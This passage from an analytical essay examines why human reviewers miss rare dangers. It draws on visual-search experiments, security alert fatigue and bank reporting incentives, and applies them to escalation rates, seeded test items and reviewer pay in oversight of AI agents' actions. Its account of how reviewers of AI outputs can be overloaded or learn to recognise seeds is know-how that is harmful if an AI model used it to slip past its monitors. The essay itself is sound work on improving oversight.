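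The employer's quota largely determines how many items a reviewer must skip to read one carefully. At 960 items in an eight-hour shift, each item gets 30 seconds, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on one has to skip three others. The employer also sets the penalty for a mistake. At a prevalence of 7.4%, reading an item for 30 seconds is worthwhile only if the reviewer would give up more than about seven minutes to avoid the penalty for a miss. If the supervisor counts items per hour and nobody checks the answers, there is no penalty, and the theory predicts that reviewers will clear the whole queue without reading it.

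### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied a similar task since 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for rare objects in cluttered images (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*). When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rise in misses, called the *low-prevalence effect*, also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

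Some of these misses are keypress errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people had often seen the target but pressed the usual "absent" key too quickly, and corrected the mistake when given the chance. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their answers doesn't remove the effect in harder searches.

People can miss even rarer targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see.

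*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one, which psychologists call a shift in criterion. Sensitivity, or how well people told targets from everything else, didn't reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results.

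The Shannon model predicts something similar, so this result is not conclusive evidence that people pay just as much attention when targets are rare. In that model, the odds that a person stops a dangerous item are e^((L + c)/λ) times the odds that they stop a safe one. With the earlier values (c = 1, L = 50, λ = 10), this ratio is about 164 at any prevalence at which the person reads. Sensitivity, by psychologists' usual measure, would still fall somewhat, from about 2.9 at a prevalence of 1% to 2.3 at 0.1%. Looking equally hard every time would also shift the criterion, as in the experiment with coloured balls, so the result fits both explanations.

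In an experiment by Chen and Howe, people searched for 13.5 seconds on average before answering "absent" when 4% of the images contained a target, and for 22.8 seconds when 44% did. They seem to give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, as rational inattention predicts.

People can miss targets because their minds wander, as well as because they give up early. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. People may let their minds wander because they don't expect to find anything, in which case the two explanations overlap. If their minds wander even when a miss would have serious consequences for them, it is hard to describe the wandering as a good use of attention.

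### Seventeen thousand alerts a week

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts sort the alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats. The survey attributes alert fatigue to detection rules that err on the side of raising an alarm, combined with analysts' limited capacity.

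*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that a typical large company's security operations centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false positives. Some studies put the false share at 60–80%. At five minutes each, 17,000 alerts would occupy 35 full-time analysts. Most of the remaining alerts, about 8,000 a week, are presumably correct detections of something minor, since a company is unlikely to face that many serious attacks. Analysts therefore seem to lack time more than they lack alerts worth reading.

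These figures measure analysts' workload but don't include how many attacks they miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines an alert triage experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work and relies on simulation. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the data breach at the retailer Target, which happened even though a vendor's product had raised alerts. We can't calculate a detection rate from this one miss because we don't know how many similar alerts analysts handled correctly.

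Some companies try to shorten the queue automatically. *CORTEX* describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close as harmless, and reports that such systems wrongly close few important ones. But if the test treats the analysts' decisions as correct, it has the same flaw as the models that learned from doctors' overrides.

*Cutting the Fuse* explains that some alert-ranking tools look for statistically unusual events, so they have trouble detecting attackers who use a computer's ordinary commands. A ranking that works well on past attacks may therefore place alerts about the most carefully disguised new ones too low for anyone to read.

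### Banks that report too much

People who submit items to a review queue may have good reason to include items of little value. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate. Banks pay fines if they fail to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks also report transactions that they don't find very suspicious, and the government can end up with less information despite receiving more reports.

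In an invented example, a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.1% chance. Filing a report costs $50, and the bank pays a fine for each case of laundering it doesn't report, so it reports a transaction if the chance of laundering times the fine exceeds $50. Investigators can check 100 reports, and all reports look alike.

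| Fine | Reports | Laundering among them | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 40 | 3.6 |
| $100,000 | 11,100 | 50 | 0.5 |

The highest fine gets every case of laundering into the reports, but investigators find almost none of them. They could still find 20 cases if the bank honestly stated in each report how suspicious it found the transaction. Or the government could charge the bank $3,000 per report. Even with the $100,000 fine, the bank would then do best to report only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

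Takáts considers the empirical evidence consistent with his model, but results from Italy are more encouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), Gara, Manaresi and colleagues compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports.

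This is evidence that pressure doesn't produce only junk, but useful reports may still become a smaller share of the total. Suppose a bank's useful reports rise from 100 to 120 while its useless ones rise from 900 to 1,480. Investigators who can check 500 reports at random would find 50 useful ones before the change and about 38 after it. Inspections may also teach banks to recognise laundering, which a fine alone doesn't do.

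An AI company could easily create the same problem. If its managers blame the classifier team for every harmful output that never reached a reviewer, but don't count reviewers' time against the team, the team will set the classifier to flag almost anything.

### How many actions to escalate

The *escalation rate* is the share of all items that a system passes to a person for review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way systems of AI agents can fail. If reviewers can be overloaded, a company might catch more dangers by lowering its escalation rate.

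*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for a coding agent using 125 actions, most of them chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk, and a language model scores the rest. Actions that score above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, and the others go ahead.

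The reviewer catches every danger up to a capacity C and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a danger is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% accurate for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further action, falling to 20% by the 65th. A dangerous action gets through if the system doesn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the escalation threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

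| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangers let through at that rate | Dangers let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 80 of the 125 actions lets through about 35 dangerous actions, while escalating all 125 lets through about 47. But this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan fitted no human data and says the simulation shows what a plausible model implies, not how real reviewers behave.

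The numbers also depend on what share of the actions are dangerous. Two thirds count as dangerous here, so even a perfect classifier would overload a reviewer with a capacity of 25. By the same formula, escalating all 83 dangerous actions and nothing else would still let about 37% of them through. In a real queue, where dangerous actions are rarer, a good classifier could help much more.

The curve is probably wrong both for fresh reviewers and for those with heavy workloads. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught only about 17% of planted commands early in a session. The curve also implies that someone who reviews 500 items a day catches about 27% of the dangerous ones, regardless of experience. An employer could check this by planting test items at random points in a shift.

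The simulation also treats Turan's labels as correct. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than this, but if they disagree about what is dangerous, their employer can't measure a detection rate without first deciding who is right.

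Rational inattention predicts that there is a best escalation rate even if reviewers never tire. Suppose 20 of 100,000 outputs a day are dangerous and there are enough reviewers to read everything. The reviewers know what share of their queue is dangerous but can't see the risk scores. Reading an output takes a minute and reveals any danger, and missing a dangerous one is as bad for the reviewer as losing 100 minutes, so reading is worthwhile if more than 1% of the queue is dangerous.

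| Outputs escalated, riskiest first | Escalation rate | Dangers among them | Prevalence in the queue | Dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 10 | 2.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 14 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 16 | 1.07% | 16 |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 17 | 0.85% | 0 |

Adding the last 500 outputs puts one more danger in the queue, but reviewers then clear everything unread and miss every danger. Real people would probably respond less abruptly, as they did in the laboratory. Showing reviewers the risk scores would prevent this collapse, but they would then read only the riskiest 500 outputs and catch 10 dangers, since just 0.8% of the next 500 are dangerous. With 1,500 outputs in the queue, hiding the scores therefore catches more dangers but requires more reading, as hiding the warning line did.

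A company could test whether reviewers miss dangerous items because they are tired or because they have learned that danger is rare. It would randomly assign reviewers to queues with different escalation rates and plant the same test items in each. If fatigue is the cause, reviewers with long queues should do well early in the shift and badly later. If learning is the cause, they should miss more from the start of the shift. The answer also matters for security, because anyone who can add items to a queue can try to overload its reviewers.

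### Seeded test items

Airports in many countries already plant test items. Their Threat Image Projection systems add a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately show the screener if they have found it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with such a system detected more threats than airports without one, and screeners found the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified.

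*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only one increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. In that method, as Chen and Howe explain, the researchers interrupted 1,000 images at 2% prevalence with ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during those blocks. People then missed targets no more often at 2% prevalence than at 50%. Similar blocks made cytologists, who look for cancer cells, and professional baggage screeners better at telling targets from harmless items. But the benefit of a block fades within a few dozen images.

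Becker and colleagues instead scattered the test items throughout the task. In their first experiment, students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the share of real targets that students found. False alarms stayed near 2% or below. The test items raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. If students counted those items, they had more reason to look under rational inattention.

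A later experiment tested whether test items help by making targets seem more common or by giving people feedback. Students looked for both Ts and Os, and 80% of the test items contained the same letter. Students found 70.5% of the real targets with that letter when there were no test items and 78.9% when there were. Leaving out the feedback didn't significantly reduce the benefit, so Becker and colleagues conclude that test items work mainly by making targets seem more common. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about prevalence affect how they search.

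It also supports the main objection to seeded items, that reviewers learn to spot the seeds. When every test item contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The test items raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 32.5% and lowered the share with an O from 10% to 7.5%. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked at about as many letters as before, but started with those that resembled the more common test item. So the test items mostly redirected attention instead of increasing it.

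Planting known dangerous outputs, or seeds, in a queue of AI outputs could be worse than useless if the seeds are too similar to each other. Suppose a company's seeds are all requests for weapon instructions, and its reviewers learn to look for those first. They might then catch all 50 seeds but only 2 of 10 real dangers, most of which involve stolen passwords. The company would measure a detection rate of 100% when the real one was 20%. Reviewers can also recognize seeds with dissimilar content, for example because they all lack a conversation history.

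Drawing seeds from a wide range of real past cases and retiring each after use would help. The company can also ask reviewers to guess which items are seeds, and have a second team reread some of the items that reviewers cleared. Rereading is the only one of these checks that measures what reviewers miss in practice, but it takes a lot of work. If one cleared item in 1,000 is dangerous, the team has to read 10,000 to find about ten misses.

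Seeding can be done openly. Chen and Howe added fake targets that raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%, and told participants that many images contained them. Participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. The researchers found no convincing evidence that, in an equally long working day, one reader with test items distinguished targets better than two independent readers without them, so they advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, so it could have missed a modest advantage. Over 40% of the images were also test items, whereas raising a queue's prevalence from 1% to 5% requires only about 4%.

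### Feedback, rotation and pay

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, so telling reviewers the outcome of every decision may not help them catch more dangers. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are. Rational inattention also predicts this effect, since a reviewer who knows that danger is rare has less reason to look.

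A lack of feedback can cause the opposite problem. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to put items in it that they would previously have left out. Similarly, if a model becomes safer, its reviewers may start blocking milder outputs, and their employer might not notice that the model has improved.

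Employers should give reviewers feedback that corrects their mistakes rather than feedback that only confirms how rare danger is. In some experiments, people found more targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. Reviewers would stop trusting a company that lied to them once they found out, but a company could instead report real misses that users or a second team discovered.

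Rotating reviewers between tasks should help if they miss dangers because they are tired or bored, and the findings on mind wandering make this plausible. It should help less if they correctly believe that danger is rare, because a break doesn't change that. Moving them briefly to a queue where danger is common might work like the blocks of frequent targets, though the benefit would probably fade after a few dozen items. These search experiments didn't test rotation, so an employer would have to try it and compare how often reviewers catch the same seeds before and after.

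Rewarding people for finding targets has more direct support. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved people's detection of rare ones. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Monitoring people may have a similar limit. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which recording searchers on video improved detection overall but did not change the gap in detection between rare and common targets.

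A bonus for catching dangerous items must be large enough to cover the pay a reviewer loses by slowing down. Suppose a reviewer earns 25 cents per item, and misses every dangerous item when spending 30 seconds on each but catches every one when spending a minute. If 1% of items are dangerous, a $20 bonus per catch adds an average of 20 cents per item, which is less than the 25 cents lost by taking the extra 30 seconds. A $30 bonus would be enough. If seeds raise the prevalence to 5% and also earn the bonus, $6 is enough. Both bonuses cost the company an average of 30 cents per item, but with seeds the reviewer earns one on every 20th item on average instead of every 100th, and so learns sooner that careful reading earns more.

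A bonus alone would also repeat the banks' mistake, because a reviewer who loses nothing by stopping safe items can collect every bonus by stopping everything. With a $30 bonus for each dangerous item stopped and a $1 deduction for each safe one, the reviewer gains on average by stopping an item only if its chance of being dangerous is above about 3%. The deduction has to be small, because a $30 deduction would lead the reviewer to clear anything more likely safe than dangerous.
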